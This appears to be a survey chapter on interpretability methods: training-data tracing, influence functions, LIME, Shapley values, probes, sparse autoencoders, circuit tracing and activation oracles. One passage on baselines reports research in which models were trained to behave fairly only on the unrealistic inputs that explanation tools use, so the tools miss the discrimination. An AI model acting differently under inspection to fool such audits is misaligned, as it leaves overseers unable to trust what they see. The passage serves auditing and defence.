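People can also start from something a model wrote and look for its source. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes OLMo's training data, which for one of the models comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OLMoTrace works in five steps:

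1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps those least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words. It keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten extracts from the training data for each passage.
4. It merges passages that overlap, and extracts that come from the same document.
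5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the question and answer.

An alphabetical index makes this fast. It lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it, so finding a passage is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The search took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found web pages containing the same words, and a user could open them to judge whether they were reliable. In another, OLMo correctly solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one line of its calculation in the training data.

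A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. OLMo could have learned about the Space Needle from many pages with different wording. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes, or even as supporting evidence.

The lack of a match also doesn't prove that the text is original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke the code into shorter fragments that many unrelated documents also contained.

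OLMoTrace doesn't need weights, activations or gradients, so it would work with any language model whose complete training data is available. Many companies keep that data secret. Black-box access is therefore not enough to use OLMoTrace, and white-box access may not be either.

### Estimating the effect of a training example

Training-data attribution is the study of how a model's output would change if a particular example had not been in its training data. The obvious method, called leave-one-out, is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. This doesn't require inspecting the model's internals, but testing every example in a set of 10,000 means training 10,000 more models.

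Influence functions estimate the same change without retraining. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace them to statistical work on linear regression from 1980, which Koh and Liang adapted to modern models in 2017. The formula is usually written for the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is:

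```
change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)
```

- n is the number of training examples.
- z is the training example to remove, and z_test is the case whose prediction we want to explain.
- θ stands for the model's weights after training, and L(z, θ) is the loss on example z with those weights.
- ∇L is the list of gradients of the loss, one for each weight. The sign ᵀ means that we multiply two lists item by item and add up the results.
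- H, the Hessian, is a table showing how each gradient of the average training loss changes when each weight changes. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

During training, each example pushes the weights in the direction that would reduce its own loss, and training ends when these pushes balance. The formula's last term is the push that would be lost if example z were removed. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ and dividing by n gives how far the weights would move before the remaining pushes balanced again. The gradients for the test case then convert this movement into a change in loss. A positive result means removing the example would make the prediction worse.

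Suppose a model predicts the same delivery time, θ, for every parcel. It was fitted to 100 parcels that took three days on average, so θ is 3. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is θ minus the true time, and H is 1. We can estimate how removing a training parcel that took six days would change the loss on a new parcel that took two. The gradients are 3 − 6 = −3 for the training parcel and 3 − 2 = 1 for the new one, so the estimated change is (1/100) × 1 × (−3) = −0.03. If we remove the training parcel and refit the model, θ falls to 2.97 and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.4702, a change of −0.0298, which is very close to the estimate.

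A method for inspecting training data needs gradients because training examples affect a finished model only through its weights. Estimating the examples' effect without retraining requires working out how the weights would have changed if the examples had been different.

Influence functions are difficult to apply to large neural networks. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would have a billion billion entries. The formula also assumes that the loss is convex, or shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which isn't true of most neural networks. Researchers have developed many approximations, but Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that influence functions still required too much computation for trillions of tokens, which is why OLMoTrace matches words instead.

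Other methods avoid the Hessian. TracIn compares the gradients of the training example and the test case at each step of training and adds up the results. Datamodels don't use gradients. Researchers train many models on different subsets of the data, then fit a linear function that predicts a model's output from which examples it was trained on. Both kinds of method can be used to estimate how training examples affect an output, but only the gradient-based kind uses the model's internals.

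Attribution can also help people clean data. *Interactive Reweighting for Mitigating Label Quality Issues* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents Reweighter, a tool that gives less weight to training examples that harm a model's predictions on a small set of checked examples. It uses gradients to estimate how each training example affects each checked one and draws these connections. If a mislabelled picture has a high weight, the user can see which checked examples are responsible and correct them. The tool displays only data, though its calculations depend on the model's internals.

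Removing one example at a time can miss a fault that many examples share. If hundreds of sunscreen pictures show people with light skin, removing any one of them will hardly change the model, even if it has learned to rely on skin colour. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that remove whole groups or average over many combinations of examples. The number of combinations doubles with every example added, so researchers must either test only a small share of them or already suspect which group causes the fault.

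## Tools that inspect outputs or query the model

People who have neither a model's training data nor its weights can still collect its answers. Some tools only display these answers, usually beside the correct ones, to show where the model goes wrong. Others change an input, run the model again and compare the results to work out what the answer depends on.

### Displays of a classifier's mistakes

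A confusion matrix, the usual display of a classifier's mistakes, is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. If a classifier mistakes 30 trucks for cars, 30 appears in the truck row under "car". The matrix doesn't show how confident the model was in each of those predictions.

*Squares*, by Ren, Amershi and colleagues, describes a display that draws one mark for each example and places it according to the predicted probability. Suppose two models have identical confusion matrices and each mistakes 30 trucks for cars, but one gives those trucks a 51% chance of being cars and the other gives them 99%. Squares would put the two models' marks at different heights. The second model's mistakes are harder to catch, because a team that checks only low-confidence predictions by hand would miss them.

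A confusion matrix also requires each example to have one correct class, but a photograph can show both a dog and a car. *MLMC* (2025) presents a display for classifiers that can give several labels to one example. The display compares classifiers example by example and label by label, and treats each one as a black box.

In *ConfusionFlow*, Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues (2019) replace each number in the confusion matrix with a small plot of how it changed during training. They tried this on a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, and its accuracy was lower on a newer test set than on the original one. The plots showed that the network confused cars and trucks about twice as often on the newer set throughout training, while most other pairs of classes looked much the same in both sets. Hinterreiter and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to a change in the data. That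 is plausible, but the plots only show which classes are affected. The new trucks might look unusual or be mislabelled, and someone would have to look at the pictures to find out.

ConfusionFlow works for any classifier because it needs only the correct labels and the predictions after each round of training. But the developers must have saved the earlier predictions, because nobody can recover them with only black-box access to the finished model.

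### Faults that appear only in combinations of features

Like the bias in the earlier loan example, a model's low accuracy may show up only in groups defined by a combination of features. Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *FairVis* with an invented classifier of coloured shapes. Its accuracy is between 66.6% and 72.2% for every group defined by one feature, but as low as 40% for groups defined by a combination. FairVis lets a user pick features such as race and sex, splits the data into every combination of their values, and plots each group's results on measures chosen from a list of ten.

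Cabrera and colleagues show how an analyst could use the tool on data from COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. They count a score above 4 out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending, and an arrest within two years as reoffending. The program had wrongly predicted reoffending for 43% of African-American men who were not arrested again, compared with around 29% of all defendants who were not arrested again.

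The same display offers a partial explanation. Almost 60% of the African-American men in the data were arrested again, against just over 40% of the white men, and a model trained for accuracy will predict an outcome more often in a group where it is more common. Earlier mathematical work showed that when groups differ in this way, a risk score can't satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once, so an analyst has to decide which measure matters most. Because the display compares predictions with the recorded labels, it also can't reveal bias in the labels themselves, which would arise if police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same conduct.

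Ten features with four values each allow nearly 10 million ways to define a group, so FairVis also suggests groups. It clusters similar people, describes each cluster by the feature values most of its members share, and sorts the clusters by whichever measure the user chooses. In the COMPAS data, it suggested a group of 249 people, mainly white women charged with felonies, with a false positive rate of 39%. In a second example, a model that predicted income was 85% accurate overall but only about 71% accurate for a cluster of mostly married women.

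Searching many small groups also produces false alarms. If a model is 85% accurate for everyone, it still has about a 5% chance of being 60% accurate or less on a random group of ten people. Among 1,000 such groups, about 50 would show accuracy that low by chance. FairVis lets users hide small groups for this reason, but that can hide real faults too. It is safer to collect more examples from any group with low accuracy and test the model again.

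### Editing an input and running the model again

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that lets people change an input and see what the model then predicts, without writing code. Displays of existing predictions can't show this. In the paper's main example, two models use census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The user finds someone for whom the models give different predictions, edits a value such as the person's capital gains, and runs both models again.

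Wexler and colleagues used only inputs and outputs, partly because people can't always access a model's internals. In trials, users were also less keen on displays of internals, which would have required them to write code for each model. Convenience is an advantage because people who can test an idea in seconds will probably test more ideas.

The What-If Tool can also find a counterfactual, a similar input that gets a different prediction. It searches the loaded dataset for the closest one. This example is realistic because it comes from real data, but it may differ from the original in many ways, especially if the dataset is small.

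Cheng, Ming and Qu (2020), in *DECE*, construct counterfactuals instead of looking for them in a dataset. For a rejected loan applicant, a counterfactual might be that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $40,000 instead of $30,000, or had a credit score of 700 instead of 600. DECE searches for several counterfactuals at once by minimising a loss with three parts:

```
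L = L_valid + λ1 × L_dist + λ2 × L_div
```

- L_valid is a penalty for candidates that don't yet get the desired prediction. It falls to zero as soon as the prediction flips, so the model needn't be confident.
- L_dist is the total distance between the candidates and the original input.
- L_div falls as the candidates move further apart, which gives the user different options to choose from.
- λ1 and λ2 set how much the last two parts count.

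Network A, the small network from the first section, shows why several options are useful. Its owner reports "high" when z exceeds 1, so the input (3, 1), with z = 2, gets "high". Lowering x2 from 1 to 0.5 brings z down to 1 and changes the report to "low". Lowering x1 from 3 to 0 also gives "low". The first change is much smaller, but someone who can't change x2 needs to know about the second.

Users of DECE can fix a feature or limit its range, which prevents some unrealistic suggestions, such as becoming younger. After the first search, the program searches again, changing only the few features that changed most. It then rounds values that must be whole numbers, such as a patient's number of pregnancies, and adjusts the result in case rounding has undone the change in the model's prediction.

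These steps don't guarantee good advice. The model would approve the applicant with a $40,000 income if every other input stayed the same, but moving to a better-paid job might also shorten the applicant's time with their current employer. A counterfactual gives the model's exact output for one set of inputs, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a person tried to change their circumstances to match those inputs.

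Counterfactuals can also test a general rule. Cheng and colleagues give the example that a body mass index below 30 almost guarantees a prediction of no diabetes. An analyst can check this by taking patients with an index below 30, keeping it below 30, and searching for changes to other features that would produce a prediction of diabetes. Finding one refutes any version of the rule that allows no exceptions. A failed search is weaker evidence, because the program may have missed a counterfactual.

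Cheng and colleagues describe DECE as model-agnostic, but its search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the candidates to reduce the loss. This requires gradients, so the search wouldn't work on the iris decision tree, and a user with only black-box access to a neural network would have to estimate gradients from extra queries. DECE shows the user only inputs and outputs, and a different search could find the same counterfactuals without gradients. Whether a tool needs internals can therefore depend on how its developers programmed it, even when its purpose and display stay the same.

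### Imitating the model with a simpler one

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the outputs of a complex one, so that people can read it in place of the original. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) uses a list of rules as the surrogate and displays it as a grid, with a row for each rule and a column for each feature. It is meant for experts in fields such as medicine who have to work with a model but know little about machine learning.

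An obvious way to check a surrogate is to measure how often it agrees with the original model, but a high score can be misleading. A one-line surrogate for network A's "high" and "low" outputs would be "high if x2 is more than 0.5, otherwise low". For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 4, this rule agrees with the network more than 99% of the time, but it leaves out x1, which sometimes decides the answer. At (0.1, 0.8), the rule gives "high" but the network gives "low". Raising x1 to 0.3 changes the network's output to "high".

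Maksymiuk, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) write in *Landscape of R packages for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* that model-agnostic explanations in general may be less accurate because they only approximate the model and ignore its structure. This criticism is fair for surrogates but not for counterfactuals, since anyone can run the original model on a counterfactual and confirm the result.

One remedy is to imitate the model only in a small region. DeepVID, the tool for image classifiers mentioned earlier, generates images that change gradually from a handwritten 4 into a handwritten 9. The images near the point where the classifier's prediction switches show where its boundary between the two digits lies. A simple surrogate fitted to the predictions there has to reproduce far less of the classifier's behavior than one covering all ten digits. But if the generated images don't look like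 anything a person would write, we may learn little from them about how the classifier separates real handwritten digits.

### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a surrogate around a single input. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in 2016. It works in five steps:

1. Divide the input into features, such as the columns of a table, the words of a text or patches of an image.
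2. Make many altered copies, each with some of the features removed. In an image, "removed" might mean painted grey.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more it resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the features' scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

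```
Σ π(m) × (f(x_m) − g(m))² + Ω(g)
```

Here m is a mask, a list with 1 for each feature kept and 0 for each one removed, and x_m is the altered copy. The complex model is f, and π(m) is the copy's weight. The squared term measures how far g's output is from f's on that copy, and the sum runs over all the copies. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps g short enough to read.

For network A and the input (3, 1), suppose removing a number means setting it to 0. The four copies give f(3, 1) = 2, f(0, 1) = 1, f(3, 0) = 0 and f(0, 0) = 0. If each removal halves the weight and there is no complexity penalty, the best linear fit gives x1 a score of 0.67 and x2 a score of 1.67. If each removal cuts the weight to a tenth, the scores become 0.91 and 1.91. The scores differ only because the weights fall at different rates.

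Neither surrogate fits all four outputs, because no linear formula can. In the real network, x1 adds 1 to the output when x2 is present and nothing when x2 is absent. A more flexible surrogate could represent this, but with many features it would soon become as hard to read as the original network.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, review methods that score the features behind a single prediction. They answer the objection that LIME fits only locally by saying that any such method needs a definition of "nearby", which is an assumption the researcher should choose and report. They describe one alternative, MAPLE, which uses decision trees to select training examples that matter for similar predictions, then fits a linear model to them. This bases the neighbourhood on real data instead of an arbitrary formula, but it doesn't make the explanation valid further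 away. People who see a list of scores can easily forget how small a region it describes.

### The Shapley value

A simpler way to score features is to remove them one at a time. For network A at (3, 1), removing x1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, and removing x2 lowers it from 2 to 0. This gives scores of 1 and 2, which add up to 3, although the output is only 2. The two features produce part of the output jointly, and this method counts that part twice.

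The Shapley value divides the joint part according to a formal definition of fairness. The economist Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to share a group's earnings among its members. For a model, the members are the features and the earnings are the difference between the prediction and the output at a baseline, the input that stands for "nothing present". The features start at their baseline values and switch to their real values one by one. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it switches. Since this credit depends on the order of switching, the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders.

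With a baseline of (0, 0), network A has two orders:

| Order | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | f(3, 0) − f(0, 0) = 0 | f(3, 1) − f(3, 0) = 2 |
| x2, then x1 | f(3, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 | f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The scores add up to 2, the whole difference between f(3, 1) and f(0, 0). The general formula groups together the orders in which the same features come before feature i:

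```
φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include i. Here d is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their real values. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is the change in output when i is added to S.

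Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the total. Two features that always have the same effect must get equal scores, and a feature that never has any effect must get zero. If one model's output is the sum of two others', its scores must be the sums of theirs. These conditions give a good reason to prefer the Shapley value for dividing a fixed total, but they don't specify what v(S) should mean when some features are absent.

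### Too many combinations to query

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of present and absent features, which means 4 combinations for two features, 1,024 for ten and 1,048,576 for twenty. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. If researchers replace absent features with values from many reference examples and average the results, every combination needs a query for each example.

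One solution is to sample orders at random and average the credit. The average is right in the long run, and four times as many orders halve the typical error. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, samples combinations instead. It uses the same kind of weighted linear fit as LIME, with no complexity penalty and with these weights:

```
π(m) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]
```

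Here k is the number of features kept, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. With ten features, a mask that keeps one has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. The formula gives infinite weight to the masks that keep all the features or none, so KernelSHAP makes the surrogate match the model exactly in those two cases.

For network A, the two scores must therefore add up to 2. The masks that keep one feature have equal weights, so the fit minimises (0 − φ1)² + (1 − φ2)². This gives φ1 = 0.5 and φ2 = 1.5, the same as before. Lundberg and Lee proved that the fit gives the Shapley values if it includes every mask. A fit to a sample of masks only estimates them, and a second run with different masks will give somewhat different scores.

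KernelSHAP needs only black-box access to a model. Faster methods exist for users who can access the model's internals. For example, TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact Shapley values.

### Which baseline, and which altered inputs

The scores depend on the baseline. Changing network A's baseline from (0, 0) to (2, 0) leaves the total at 2, but x1 now gets 0 and x2 gets 2. Once x1 is at least as large as x2, raising x1 further has no effect. For images, developers often use a black baseline, which gives no credit to black pixels even if a model recognises a black cat by its colour.

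Sarpong and Commey reply that scores should change with the baseline, because each baseline sets a different comparison. In network A, scores computed with the baseline (0, 0) explain why the output is 2 for (3, 1) but 0 for (0, 0), and scores computed with the baseline (2, 0) explain why it is 2 for (3, 1) but 0 for (2, 0). They see a fault only when researchers omit the baseline or present their scores as the only correct ones. This answers the charge that the method is inconsistent, but it helps a rejected loan applicant less. The applicant has to be told whether the comparison is with an average applicant, a successful one or a row of zeros, and may not know which would be most useful.

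More seriously, mixing two inputs can create a case that never occurs. Suppose a 60-year-old has worked for 35 years and the baseline is a 25-year-old who has worked for two. One of the mixtures is a 25-year-old with 35 years of work. The training data contains no such people, so the model's output for them may be close to arbitrary, yet it still affects the scores. LIME has the same weakness. Slack and colleagues, whose work Sarpong and Commey describe, showed that someone could exploit it to hide discrimination. They trained models that discriminated on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic ones that LIME and KernelSHAP use, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination.

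Researchers can avoid impossible inputs by filling in absent features with values that suit the ones present. If the age is 25, the program would draw a number of working years that is plausible at that age. This requires a second model of how the features go together, which may also have errors. It also changes what the scores mean. If a loan model uses age and ignores years of work, years of work can still get a nonzero score because it helps to predict age.

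Researchers disagree about which version is better. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues prefer to change features independently, because filling them in to match the other features confuses correlation with cause. Aas and colleagues prefer realistic inputs for uses such as risk management. Changing features independently seems better for finding which inputs a model uses, because it gives no credit to inputs the model ignores. But it offers little protection against a model built to deceive, so an auditor who suspects deception should also test realistic inputs.

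These choices help explain why attribution methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features identically. Sarpong and Commey argue that such comparisons reveal little about the model unless the methods use the same baseline and treat absent features the same way. They propose a checklist of ten things to report, including the baseline, the number of samples and the random seeds. Following it would make results easier to repeat and compare, though two carefully reported methods could still give different answers.

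### Querying language models

The same methods are harder to use on language models, and Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem. A classifier usually gives the same output for the same input, but a language model usually picks each next word at random according to its probabilities, so one prompt can produce many answers. A tester who changes a prompt and gets a different answer can't tell whether the change caused it.

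Repeated sampling deals with this by turning the answers into a number. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a user's age affects a chatbot's advice about a headache. The tester sends the same message 100 times with an age of 30 and 100 times with an age of 70. The chatbot recommends seeing a doctor in 48 of the first set and 62 of the second. The gap is 14 percentage points, and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 7 points, which makes this moderate evidence of an effect. Asking once at each age would be nearly useless. If the true rates are 48% and 62%, a single pair of answers would point in the wrong direction about 18% of the time.

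Making the model always choose its most probable next word would remove most of the randomness, but the test would cover a setting that ordinary users may never use. A better precaution is to add a control, such as rewording the message without changing its meaning. If the rewording also shifts the rate by 14 points, the result for age is much less interesting.

Someone also has to decide whether each answer recommends a doctor. People can read the two sets side by side, preferably without knowing which age each answer was for. This can also reveal differences that nobody thought to count, such as a more alarming tone towards older users. With thousands of answers, testers may use another language model to classify them, and its mistakes then affect the result.

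Shapley values can also be calculated for prompts. The features might be the prompt's sentences, and v(S) might be the share of answers that recommend a doctor when only the sentences in S are present. A four-sentence prompt has 16 versions, so collecting 100 answers to each requires 1,600 answers. A ten-sentence prompt would require 102,400. Sampling combinations, as KernelSHAP does, would reduce this number but make the estimates noisier.

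Choosing a baseline is a problem here too. Deleting a sentence may leave a prompt that no user would write, while replacing it with a neutral one requires deciding what counts as neutral. The size of the features also matters. If a user writes "I have not had a fever", deleting the word "not" reverses the meaning, but deleting the whole sentence only removes some information. Scores for words and scores for sentences therefore measure different things, even for the same prompt and model.

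## Tools that read activations, gradients and weights

A chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, but its activations for a given text don't depend on which word it picks next, so reading them avoids some of the repeated sampling that black-box tests need. Activations are hard to interpret because they are long lists of unlabelled numbers. Early tools displayed the numbers for users to interpret, while newer ones are designed to translate them into concepts, words or whole sentences.

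### Displays of raw activations

Researchers at Harvard built LSTMVis in 2016 for networks that read a text one word at a time and update a list of hidden values after each word. The user selects a phrase, say "a very large dog", and the tool finds the hidden values that stay high throughout it. It then searches for other stretches of text where the same values are high together. If the matches are phrases like "an old wooden chair", the user may guess that these values mark a noun and the words describing it. Matches that don't fit suggest the guess is wrong or too narrow.

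ActiVis, a 2017 tool from researchers at Georgia Tech and Facebook, compares groups of examples in a grid with a row for each group and a column for each neuron. It colours each cell by the neuron's average activation for that group. If a neuron averages 3 on the trucks that a classifier recognises and 0.4 on the trucks it mistakes for cars, the user might suspect that the classifier needs this neuron to recognise trucks. The average hides variation within a group, since a neuron that gives 6 for half the recognised trucks and 0 for the rest also averages 3.

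AEVis (2018) deals with images altered slightly to fool a classifier, such as one that still looks like a panda to us but that the network classifies as a monkey. For each image, AEVis looks for the smallest set of neurons that is enough to produce the network's prediction and draws it as a path through the layers. The paths for the normal and altered images overlap at first and then diverge. The user can look at the neurons near where they diverge, and the image patches that activate those neurons, to find out what the alteration changed.

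All three tools rely on a person to interpret a few neurons at a time. Large language models have far too many neurons for this, and by 2020 many researchers also doubted that single neurons had clear meanings. They began to look for better units of analysis.

### Probes and lenses

Most of the newer tools are for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds to the numbers in these lists, and the running total for a token is called the residual stream. A layer's attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network with one row of hidden units, processes each token separately. Researchers usually mean these hidden units when they refer to a language model's neurons. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual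 stream by the unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

A linear probe tests whether a layer's activations contain a particular piece of information. To build a probe for French, researchers collect texts labelled as French or not, run the model on them, save the activations from one layer, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. For a new text, the probe returns a single score.

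A probe can find information that has no effect on the output. In network A, the average of the two hidden values equals x1 whenever x1 is at least as large as x2, so a probe can recover x1. At the input (3, 1), for example, the hidden values are 4 and 2, which average 3, but small changes in x1 there don't change the output.

Probes also rely on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) accepts that linear probes work well but advises researchers not to build on this idea in general. Hewitt found a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four strengths. If the direction alone determined the concept, changing the strength would only make one effect weaker or stronger. This seems a more serious problem for people who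 interpret directions than for people who use probes, because probe users can check their probes on held-out labelled examples.

The logit lens needs no labels or training. It multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last, to produce a ranking of tokens. If a text asks for the capital of France, "Paris" might reach the top several layers before the end. The method assumes that the layer it reads stores information in the same format as the last layer, which may not be true of early layers.

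Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens that corrects for differences in format:

```
logit lens:     scores = U × h
Jacobian lens:  scores = U × J × h
```

Here h is the residual stream at the middle layer and U is the unembedding matrix. J is a table of gradients, averaged over many tokens, that shows how the final layer changes when each number in the middle layer changes slightly. Some tokens have very noisy gradients. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe a version that sorts activations into clusters, fits a table to each, and combines the tables with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. Both versions use averages, so they show which words a state usually leads to and may miss an unusual effect in a particular text.

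### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its builder thought to look for, and a lens returns only single tokens. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Jiang and colleagues used to describe training texts, is meant to find the concepts by itself. It turns a layer's activations, a, into a longer list of features, f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

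```
f = max(0, W_e × a + b_e)
â = W_d × f + b_d
loss = |a − â|² + λ × Σ f
```

W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d are the autoencoder's own weights. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, and λ sets how much it counts. Each column of W_d is the direction that one feature stands for. Developers usually fix these columns at length 1, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny features and long directions. (Some newer versions drop the penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest features.)

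Suppose a layer has two units, with activations (4, 3), and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). It could rebuild the activations exactly from the first two features, at strengths 4 and 3, or from the third alone, at strength 5. With λ = 0.2, the third feature alone gives a lower minimum loss (0.99, at strength 4.9) than the first two (1.38). If the third direction corresponds to something like "legal language", the autoencoder has replaced two ambiguous numbers with one that people can interpret.

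Training doesn't label the features, so a person or a language model reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label, which may be too broad or wrong. The penalty favours short descriptions of the activations, which may not match the steps of the model's calculation. Autoencoders can score well on some common measures even when trained on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

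### Circuit tracing

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that this is hard to trace with sparse autoencoder features because each is usually a combination of extremely many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear step. They instead use transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input through sparse features, so that these features stand in for the MLP's calculation.

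Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) extends this to a whole model. The method has five main steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. At each layer it reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. For one prompt, replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add back whatever it got wrong, so that the final output is unchanged.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors at the values they had for this prompt.
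4. Calculate the direct effect of every input token, active feature and error term on later features and on the output's logits.
5. Remove the weak connections and draw the rest as a graph.

*Paper of the Day*, a reader's summary of the method, explains that the third step makes the effects between features linear, so they can be added up along a path. Because of this step, the graph can't explain why the attention heads attended where they did. The error terms mark the part of the calculation that the transcoder failed to capture, and if they account for most of the effect, the graph explains little.

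The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers need to test it on the original model. Users of the *circuit-tracer* library can change a feature's value and see how the output changes. If a graph suggests that a model got from "Dallas" to "Austin" through a feature for Texas, suppressing that feature should make "Austin" less likely.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down completely in this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now gives more priority to work that could help with safety soon, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Finding out why a model did something odd may not require a complete account of its parts.

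### Models that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model they want to study, which they call the target. They run the target on a text and save its activations. They then give the oracle a question, such as whether the text is positive, preceded by one placeholder token for each saved activation. As the oracle processes the placeholders, they add the saved activations to its residual stream:

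```
h' = h + |h| × v / |v|
```

Here h is the oracle's state at the placeholder, v is the saved activation, and the bars stand for length. If h has length 10 and v has length 40, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. This scaling keeps activations from different layers at a size the oracle can handle.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks. In one, the oracle answers questions about the target's system prompt. In another, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations it receives. No one has to label data for this last task, so researchers can make as many examples as they like.

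An activation oracle can answer a question correctly without extracting any information about the target model's reasoning. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. The tool has then recovered only the input, even though it reads internals, and the user could have learned as much by showing the text to any capable language model. Questions whose answers aren't in the text avoid this problem.

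The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. Natural-language autoencoders avoid this by asking nothing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a target model together. The "verbalizer" receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The "reconstructor" sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Their shared loss is the squared distance between the original activation, h, and the rebuilt one:

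```
loss = average of |h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))|²
```

A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to rebuild. The fraction of variance explained measures how accurately the pair rebuilds activations. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if every reconstruction is exact. The finished pairs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

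This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two networks could develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on ordinary summaries written by another model. In early experiments without this step, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though the reconstructions kept improving. The summaries may have introduced biases, because they were a model's guesses about what a language model would attend to.

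The researchers tested one description by editing it. A model was writing a rhyme about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words to make the description about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time. This supports the claim that the model had planned its rhyme, at least in this case.

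The verbalizer's descriptions often get details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, it may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They also point out that the verbalizer is a black box, so a reader can't tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. A probe or sparse autoencoder applies a simple formula, which limits how much it can fabricate, but it may miss information that such a formula can't extract.

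### Measuring influence on the output

Gradient saliency helps people find out what an output depends on by scoring each input feature by how fast the output changes with it. For network A at (3, 1), the scores are 0 and 2. Words aren't numbers, so for a language model researchers take gradients with respect to the list of numbers that represents each token. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer yes-or-no questions about fields such as a car's price and colour. Its saliency tool gives each field one score, based on the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no".

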